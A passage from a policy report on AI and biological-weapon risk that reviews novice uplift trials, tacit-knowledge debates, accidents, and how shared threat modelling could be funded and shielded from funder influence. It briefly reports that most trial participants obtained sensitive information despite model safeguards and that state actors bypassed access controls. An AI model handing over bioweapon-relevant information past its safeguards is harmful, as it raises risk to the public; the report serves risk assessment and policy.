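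Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems reasonable, because the risk comes from skilled people and accidents as well as from what novices can do in a laboratory.

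The same caution applies to newer surveys. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts may be right, but their answers are better evidence of what they fear than of what AI can do.

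### Results since the summer of 2025

AI helps novices much more when they work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes that result less impressive. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

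Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also said that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". That finding comes from its internal studies, so it is hard to compare with Active Site's trial.

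One explanation for the gap between the computer and the laboratory is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by re-examining the AI group's chats and notebooks from one task that most participants had failed. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

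Choosing the materials required only a computer, and the AI models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If so, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, though perhaps less than we would expect from the 41% figure. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been the most able of the group, and others given the same good advice might do worse in the lab.

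The latest trial suggests the opposite, at least for planning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes how 20 novices spent five hours writing plans for a hypothetical biological weapon. Half used the company's new model, Beam, and half used an existing model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial tested whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, not whether AI helps at all. The trial was also very small.

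*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also cites a finding that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a live virus from ordered DNA. A novice might still fail with accurate guidance, and nobody seems to have published a large laboratory trial of the 2026 models. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the outcome of such a trial, and the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed. They made that prediction after seeing the first trial's results but before Rodriguez and colleagues explained them.

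### How long inexperience will protect people

Some biologists think the field relies too much on tacit knowledge as a defence. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say the term covers very different skills. A beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques in days or weeks, but may need years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They argue that misuse may require only the simpler skills, which thousands of students, including teenagers, learn every year.

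Active Site's trial supports part of this. Experts had thought that beginners would find growing cells hard because it depends on manual skill and visual judgement, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. But the participants had about 150 hours each in a well-equipped laboratory, and more than nine out of ten did not complete the core tasks. Students also learn from someone who can correct them, whereas Aum's biologists had to work in secret. AI could provide some of that correction if, for example, it can recognise from a photograph what went wrong. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded one, so the trial was a weak test of this.

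### Was the evidence for AI biorisk too thin?

Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that popular concerns about AI and biological weapons lacked scientific support. The studies were few, often speculative and not always open about their methods. They also wrote that access to information was only an early step in the chain from intention to release, and that nobody had measured its effect on the later steps. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain, and to pay more attention to specialised biological tools than to general chatbots.

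This was a fair description of the evidence at the time, and the laboratory trial supports their main argument, that a high score on a biology test does not make a novice dangerous. But they judged that the models of 2024 gave people little beyond what was on the internet, and newer models give more, as the results on computer tasks show. They also thought the danger from specialised tools was limited, because the tools were unreliable outside simulations. According to Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus.

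Evidence of real attempts is still sparse. When Anthropic disclosed five biological cases in September 2026, it described them as evidence that "state actors of concern" were behind significant dual-use research and routinely bypassed its access controls, not as evidence of imminent threats. If these cases are typical, both people who worry about AI misuse and those who are sceptical have focused too much on lone beginners. Hardly anyone has tested how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work, although they need less help than beginners to become dangerous.

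### Looking in the wrong places

Another criticism is that people who anticipate misuse look mainly where they have looked before. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans argued that lists of pathogens and suspicious organisations are still essential but direct most of the effort to known dangers. He thought new dangers were likely to come from the fields that get the least attention. His main example was the drug company that had never considered the misuse of its own software. He proposed treating all research as dual-use and encouraging scientists to think about security from the start of a project.

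The impact statements at NeurIPS suggest that warnings soon become meaningless when they are attached to everything. Evans wanted funders to try different methods of anticipating misuse and record which ones worked, not to review every experiment. His examples included advisory groups that DARPA sets up for particular programmes, and a genome institute that includes security and ethics specialists when it reviews proposals. These methods are more promising than a universal form because someone with relevant knowledge asks about a particular project.

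Edward You, who helped to write the 2010 guidance on DNA orders for the FBI, has a related regret. He explains in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that he and his colleagues, who were biologists, officials and security specialists, asked what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less with the second question. He would now invite people who understand logistics and how suppliers deal with customers. Aum's history supports this view, since its purchases and its neighbours' complaints were easier to notice than its science.

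### Accidents

Others think the focus on misuse leads people to neglect accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that laboratory accidents are well documented, in weapons programmes as well as ordinary research. It argues that AI will let more people attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and staff of poorly equipped laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety training. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* made a similar case in October 2026.

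GovAI proposes four first steps:

- Developers should require proof of good safety practice before they give anyone access to the riskiest biological AI tools.
- A central register should collect accidents and near misses that involve AI.
- Insurers, investors and grant-makers should check safety standards before they commit money.
- Self-driving laboratories should have containment rules, including conditions under which an experiment stops for review.

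The usual reply is that most accidents are small, while a deliberate attack could be designed to kill as many people as possible. GovAI largely accepts this and presents safety as a foundation for other defences, not a substitute. Preventing accidents and preventing attacks also overlap, since a laboratory that tracks its dangerous samples is less likely to lose one and more likely to notice a theft. Sverdlovsk showed that people in a weapons programme can kill their own neighbours by mistake before anyone uses the weapon. A group that models only deliberate release would leave out such deaths.

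The register would also make it easier to judge what works. Accidents and near misses are common enough to count, so a laboratory can see whether a new rule reduces them. But successful biological attacks are so rare that nobody can tell this way whether a rule reduces misuse.

### Do warnings give attackers ideas?

Warnings about misuse sometimes draw attackers' attention to a technology. In an April 1999 memo, which journalists later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda then started a small programme and recruited a trained microbiologist, though there is no good evidence that it ever had a working biological weapon.

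The repeated claim that biological weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention. He did not need technical details, so removing the sensitive parts of a paper would not have helped. But if nobody had talked about the danger, companies might not have begun to screen DNA orders. Exaggerated warnings may also draw some attackers into a difficult project that fails, though those attackers may then try another weapon, as Aum did when it turned to nerve agents after its biological weapons failed.

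People who warn the public can at least avoid saying that AI lets anyone make a biological weapon. Active Site's results suggest that this was false in 2025, and al-Zawahiri noticed claims of this kind. Warnings that also describe the obstacles and the defences would be more accurate and less inviting to would-be attackers.

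## Who pays for shared threat modelling, and how else could it be funded?

A laboratory trial of the newest AI models and a regular check on old forecasts would both cost money. A shared threat model based on such evidence also needs funding every year. Several funders now spend large sums on biosecurity and AI safety, but mostly on equipment, software and tests of AI models. Few offer grants for experts from different fields to build a threat model together, and money for keeping one current is even harder to find.

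Nobody seems to have added up what the world spends on shared threat modelling. The case that it is underfunded therefore rests on the terms of the available grants and on each possible funder's reasons to let someone else pay.

### Why funders hold back

A shared threat model helps many people who did not pay for it. If one bank commissions a study of voice fraud and publishes it, rival banks can use it for free. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) similarly says that some valuable health datasets may never exist because "no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them". A threat model is harder to sell than a dataset because its main benefit is that an attack does not happen.

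Academic researchers also have a reason to avoid threat modelling, because universities hire and promote people largely for what they publish, and the most useful parts of a threat model may be too dangerous to publish. For example, the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, paid the firm Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. The Frontier Model Forum withheld the prompts and related papers until reviewers could check them for information hazards. A firm can wait for this review more easily than a doctoral student who needs a paper to graduate.

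The work also does not fit within one discipline. A panel of virologists or computer scientists may be right that a proposal contains nothing new in their own field. Responsibilities are similarly divided within government. In the United States, the State Department works on weapons abroad, NIST tests AI models, the health department funds biologists and the FBI investigates suspects. A threat model would help all of them, but producing one is no agency's main job, so each can reasonably expect another to pay.

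### What philanthropists and companies pay for

Philanthropy is the largest source of money open to applicants. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funded some of the early work on mirror life, wrote in its *Request for Proposals* (2026) that it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. It would consider requests ranging from a small grant for one person to several years of support for an organisation, and it limited initial applications to 500 words. The call closed on 11 May, and Coefficient Giving did not know when it would open another.

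Its priorities were protective equipment and clean air, safeguards for AI and biotechnology, policy work, and bringing talented people into the field. Some of its examples would help with a threat model, such as regular tests of whether a well-resourced group could get round AI companies' safeguards, or work on how to detect and disrupt bioterrorists, but none is itself a shared threat model. Coefficient Giving was open to other ideas but thought them less likely to succeed. It especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by "a concrete real-world outcome", which is a hard test to meet for people whose work produces a better understanding of a danger.

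AI companies pay partly through the AI Safety Fund, which raised over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. In December 2025 it gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, an average of about $455,000 each, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) offered biosecurity projects $350,000 to $600,000 for at most a year.

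The grants went to technical research. For example, SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. These projects provide evidence about uplift, but not about who might attack or why. They were also slow to start. The deadline for biosecurity applicants was 20 January 2025, and the public announcement came nearly 11 months later, though the winners may have heard sooner. A test designed around the models of early 2025 could have been out of date before the money arrived.

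OpenAI also makes smaller grants. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses and gave them $1 million in total, an average of about $71,000 each. It offered up to $1 million more in credits for using its models. The projects last six months, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

One of these grants went to NTI, which will find out whether people in different countries can legally share information about biological risks from AI, and then design a basic system for doing so. NTI's share of the money is not public, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. Hayley Severance of NTI told the magazine that AI developers and biosecurity experts need to "know the boundaries in which they can have those discussions". The project will not produce a threat model, but an international group would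 struggle to build one without knowing what its members can legally share.

### What governments pay for

The US State Department and the European Commission have both offered money for parts of a threat model. The State Department's $4 million competition, which closed on 21 July 2026, concerned the misuse of AI models that design molecules. *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (U.S. Department of State, 2026) lists risk assessments, workshops and tabletop exercises among the activities eligible for up to two years of support. The department also asked for practical products, such as software and guidelines, and favoured projects that go beyond "basic awareness raising".

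The full call allows for two to five awards, while the U.S. Department of State's summary listing gives the expected number as three. In an earlier edition, the department invited international organisations to apply. In 2026 the lead applicant had to be based in the United States but could include a foreign partner, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

The European grant is the closest match to shared threat modelling. In its *Horizon Europe* work programme, the European Commission budgeted €3 million for research on how terrorists could misuse synthetic biology. It wants a diverse group of organisations to review current and future risks, point out what needs closer monitoring and identify gaps in the law. Applications closed on 5 November 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Horizon Europe 2026-27*. Oddly, the Commission also expects the work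 to reach "technology readiness level" 4 or 5, which normally describes a technology tested in a laboratory or a realistic setting. Applicants may therefore add a software tool that the review does not need.

The UK Cabinet Office's £2 million competition, *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026), invited proposals for detectors, AI that helps to develop medicines, and protective equipment. It planned five to seven awards of roughly £100,000 to £500,000, each for no more than 12 months. Every project had to bring a technology closer to use, and the Cabinet Office did not want consultancy or "paper-based studies". A team that wanted to work out which attacks the new detectors should look for would have needed other funding.

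| Funder | Total | Size of each grant | Longest term | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $100 million expected in 2026 | No fixed size | Several years | Equipment, AI tests, policy work, training |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million raised | $350,000–600,000 for biosecurity | One year | Tests of AI models, technical safeguards |
| OpenAI's policy grants | $1 million, plus credits | About $71,000 on average | Six months | Policy research, including rules for sharing information |
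| US State Department | $4 million | $800,000–2 million on average | Two years | Risk assessments, workshops, exercises and tools |
| European Commission | €3 million | About €3 million | Applicants propose one | A review of bioterrorism risks |
| UK Cabinet Office | £2 million | About £100,000–500,000 | One year | Devices and tools |

Larger sums are coming, but again mostly for work other than shared threat modelling. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, not cash. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The grants cover four subjects, including cybersecurity and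 the effects of AI on young people. In biology, the foundation wants to keep dangerous materials from malicious people, detect outbreaks early and improve defences such as protective equipment.

A smaller grant may do more to improve threat models. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to study how well AI test scores reflect ability in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). Active Site's trial suggested that test scores and laboratory ability can differ widely.

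A threat model can inform spending on protective equipment, and it costs little compared with the equipment. There is a reasonable case for putting equipment first, because a good respirator works against a virus that no expert foresaw, which is why Zaremba wants defences that do not depend on the pathogen. If nobody can predict the attack, a long study of possible attacks may be a poor use of money. Even then, somebody has to decide how many respirators to buy, who should get them and whether the next million would do more good if spent on DNA screening.

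### How much a threat model costs

The hypothetical budget below compares one workshop for 25 people with a standing group that has four staff and holds three such workshops a year. In it, travel costs $2,500 per participant and each staff member costs $150,000 a year.

| | One workshop | Standing group, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $150,000 (two people for half a year) | $600,000 (four people all year) |
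| Travel | $62,500 | $187,500 |
| Venue | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$232,500** | **$847,500** |

Three workshops organised separately would cost $697,500, so the standing group costs $150,000 more, which is one person's pay. In return, the same people collect evidence and revise the estimates between meetings. Once the staff are in place, an extra meeting costs $82,500, so the group could afford to meet early when a new AI model changes the threats.

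The budget leaves out some expenses. The experts are unpaid, which a self-employed fraud investigator may be less willing to accept than a professor. Paying everyone $1,000 a day for two days would add $50,000 to the cost of each meeting and bring the standing group's annual cost to $997,500. A university would also charge overheads, and handling secret material would require secure rooms and computers.

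| Grant | Workshops it would pay for | Time it would support the standing group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy grants (average) | Less than a third of one | One month |
| AI Safety Fund (biosecurity) | One or two | 5 to 8½ months |
| State Department (average for two to five awards) | Three to eight | 11 to 28 months, though the limit is 24 |
| European Commission (at one dollar to the euro) | Twelve | 3½ years |

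Most of these funders could pay for a workshop, which may be why the field has held so many. A standing group is much harder to fund. The largest biosecurity grant from the AI Safety Fund would run out before the end of the first year, and the fund would not support a longer project. If the State Department divided its funding equally between two awards, each would support the group for the full two years, but if it made three, each would last about 19 months.

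Coefficient Giving could pay for the group with less than 1% of the money it expected to direct to biosecurity in 2026. For a funder of that size, the obstacles are therefore the form of the grant and the lack of an obvious product, not the amount. The decision is harder for a government department with a small budget, because $847,500 is more than a fifth of the total funding in the State Department's competition.

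### A fixed share of research budgets

One way to avoid competing for grants is to take a fixed share of the budget for the technology itself. The Human Genome Project set aside such a share to study its ethical, legal and social implications. James Watson promised this funding in 1988, when he was about to lead the work at NIH. The share began at about 3% and later rose to 5%, which Congress wrote into law for NIH in 1993.

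The arrangement gave researchers steady funding, and their budget grew with the project. They studied genetic testing, privacy and discrimination, and helped make the case for a 2008 law that bars US health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes.

But critics complained that the research had too little effect on policy. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives said that the programme had no adequate way to turn its findings into policy, and called for an independent body. The programme had a policy working group, but it depended on the genome project's managers for staff and money. Its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, and the agencies dissolved the group the following year. Most of the programme's money had gone to academics, who wrote papers, as their grants required.

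A set-aside for threat modelling should therefore fund a group that officials have to answer, as well as separate studies. In a large programme it could be less than 5%, since 3% of the £100 million for Britain's laboratory would be £3 million, more than the Cabinet Office's whole competition. A similar share of a small programme would achieve much less. Even 5% of the State Department's $4 million is $200,000, which would not pay for one workshop.

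A set-aside also needs a budget that outsiders can see. Public funders publish theirs, but the companies that train the leading AI models decide privately what to spend on research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and press reports said the team had never received anything close to that share. The team did a different kind of safety research, but its case shows how hard it is to enforce a voluntary percentage.

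### Membership fees and levies

People who benefit from a threat model could also pay for it together. In 1999 US financial firms set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, whose members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Members pay fees, and larger firms pay more.

Suppose 20 banks join a standing group on voice fraud that costs $847,500 a year and saves each of them $100,000. The fee is $42,375, so each bank gains $57,625. But if one bank leaves and can still read the findings, it gains the full $100,000, while the fee for the other 19 rises to about $44,600. If too many banks reason this way, the group collapses, though it was worth more than twice its cost. (These numbers are invented too.)

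The group could share its findings only with members, which would give banks a reason to join. But small firms that cannot afford the fee would remain exposed, and criminals may target them instead. A fair compromise would be to publish general warnings immediately and give members the detailed estimates, the data and a say in which subjects to study next. Members' influence over subjects should be limited, because if AI developers paid for a similar group, they might prefer it to study criminals' habits rather than weaknesses in their own safeguards.

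Governments can also pay membership fees. Members of the OPCW pay according to the size of their economies, which spreads the cost but leaves the organisation short when a large member pays late. Unpaid contributions have also at times put meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention at risk.

A compulsory levy stops companies from opting out. Betting companies in Britain used to donate money for research, prevention and treatment, and critics said this let the industry influence what researchers studied. In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what operators keep after paying out winnings. Public bodies now distribute the money. It is too early to know whether the research has improved, but a company can no longer stop paying because it dislikes a result.

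A levy on AI developers could be tiny. A charge of 0.01% on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $1 million, enough for the standing group. Deciding who pays is the difficulty. A levy on revenue would miss a developer that gives away its model's weights and earns nothing from them. A levy on the computing power used in training would reach that developer, but not a company in a country without the levy. Parliament or Congress would also have to pass a law, and a finance ministry might later spend the money on something else.

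### Long contracts and host governments

Governments already buy some security research through contracts that can last for years. In 2022 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited bids for a contract to develop and test technology against weapons of mass destruction, worth up to $4 billion over ten years, according to Edwards (2022), in *DTRA Seeks Proposals for $4B Combating Weapons of Mass Destruction IDIQ*. NIST has used smaller agreements with several contractors to get tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. These run for one year, with four further one-year options, according to GovSignals' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*.

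These terms are less secure than they sound. The defence contract is guaranteed for five years at most, because the other five are options. NIST's agreements set the terms for any orders it places, but do not require it to place any. An official can therefore end the work by not exercising an option or not placing an order. JASON nearly closed after the Pentagon let its contract lapse. Three years of guaranteed funding is more useful to a standing group than a contract that might last ten.

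The US government's federally funded research and development centres, some of which RAND and MITRE run, are a more suitable model. An agency sponsors each centre under an agreement of up to five years, and must review whether it still needs the centre before renewing. The centres can see sensitive government data, and in return they accept strict limits on commercial work. A threat modelling group could join an existing centre without waiting for Congress to create a new one. But each centre depends heavily on its sponsor, so the model would be better suited to a group that advises one government than to one that several countries need to trust.

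One country can host an international group and pay for it. Britain provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Switzerland supports the Spiez conferences. A host can start quickly because it doesn't have to agree with other governments on how to split the cost, and it can offer offices, visas and legal protection as well as money. The sums are small for a rich country. But other governments may suspect that the host is choosing the experts or the questions, and a new finance minister can cut the budget. Switzerland probably benefits from its reputation for neutrality. A group funded solely by the United States or China would find it harder to recruit from the other country.

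### Protecting a group from its funders

Every funder has some interest in the conclusions of a threat model. An AI company would prefer to find that its model adds little danger, and a charity that has spent ten years working on a danger would prefer to find that the danger is real. There is good reason to take this seriously, because reviews of medical research have found that studies funded by the manufacturer of a drug or device reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies do.

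The AI Safety Fund began with sensible protections against donor influence. Applicants had to comply with its conflict-of-interest policy, and the fund promised that critics of its donors could still win grants. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, the corporate donors' own organisation, took over. The Forum now manages money for research on those donors' products. The rules may be unchanged, but a researcher who finds problems with a member's model has more reason to worry about getting another grant.

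Some philanthropic funders also have ties to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, a main donor to Coefficient Giving, were both early investors in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). Staff also move between funders. The foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving (The Next Web, *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*). A group with several backers may therefore depend on fewer independent people than its list of donors suggests, though none of this proves that anyone has distorted a finding.

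Government money has more explicit conditions. The U.S. Department of State will advise its grantees on whom to invite to workshops, keep the work in line with the administration's priorities, and review and clear workshop materials and other products. Some of this is sensible, since officials may spot an information hazard that the researchers missed. But a group that concluded that an American policy had made misuse easier would need the department's clearance to say so. The European Commission has narrower power. For up to four years after the project ends, it can object if the researchers transfer ownership of the results or license them exclusively. This affects who may use the findings more than it affects their content.

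Gifts of credits and model access create a less obvious dependence. Britain's new laboratory will need access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to study them, and could not easily replace that access if a company withdrew it after a critical report. NTI has a similar but smaller conflict of interest, because it takes money and credits from OpenAI while publishing horizon scans that cover OpenAI's models. The grant was probably less than $100,000, which is unlikely to sway an organisation of NTI's size, but NTI should disclose it in the scans.

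The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, is probably the best model for handling such conflicts. When it was founded in 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry agreed to split its core costs equally. The two funders wanted opposite things from the research, and neither could choose the studies. One committee of scientists commissions the work, and a separate one reviews the results. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Using money that came partly from car makers, the institute had other scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings.

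A threat modelling group could copy much of this. AI companies and governments could each pay half, and an outside institution such as a national academy could appoint the experts. The contract might add a few terms:

- No single funder provides more than a quarter of the budget.
- Funders commit their money for three years at the start, and cannot withdraw it because of a finding.
- Funders may correct factual errors before publication, but have 30 days to do so and no veto.
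- People who do not work for the funders decide what to withhold as an information hazard, and the report states that something is missing.
- If the organisation that manages the money closes, it passes to a named successor that the funders do not control.

The quarter limit would be hard to meet because so few funders are interested. If the group cannot find four, it could accept a larger share from one funder for the first year and publish the exact amounts. It should also save six months' costs, or $423,750 in the illustration, so that it has time to look for another funder if it publishes something an existing one dislikes.
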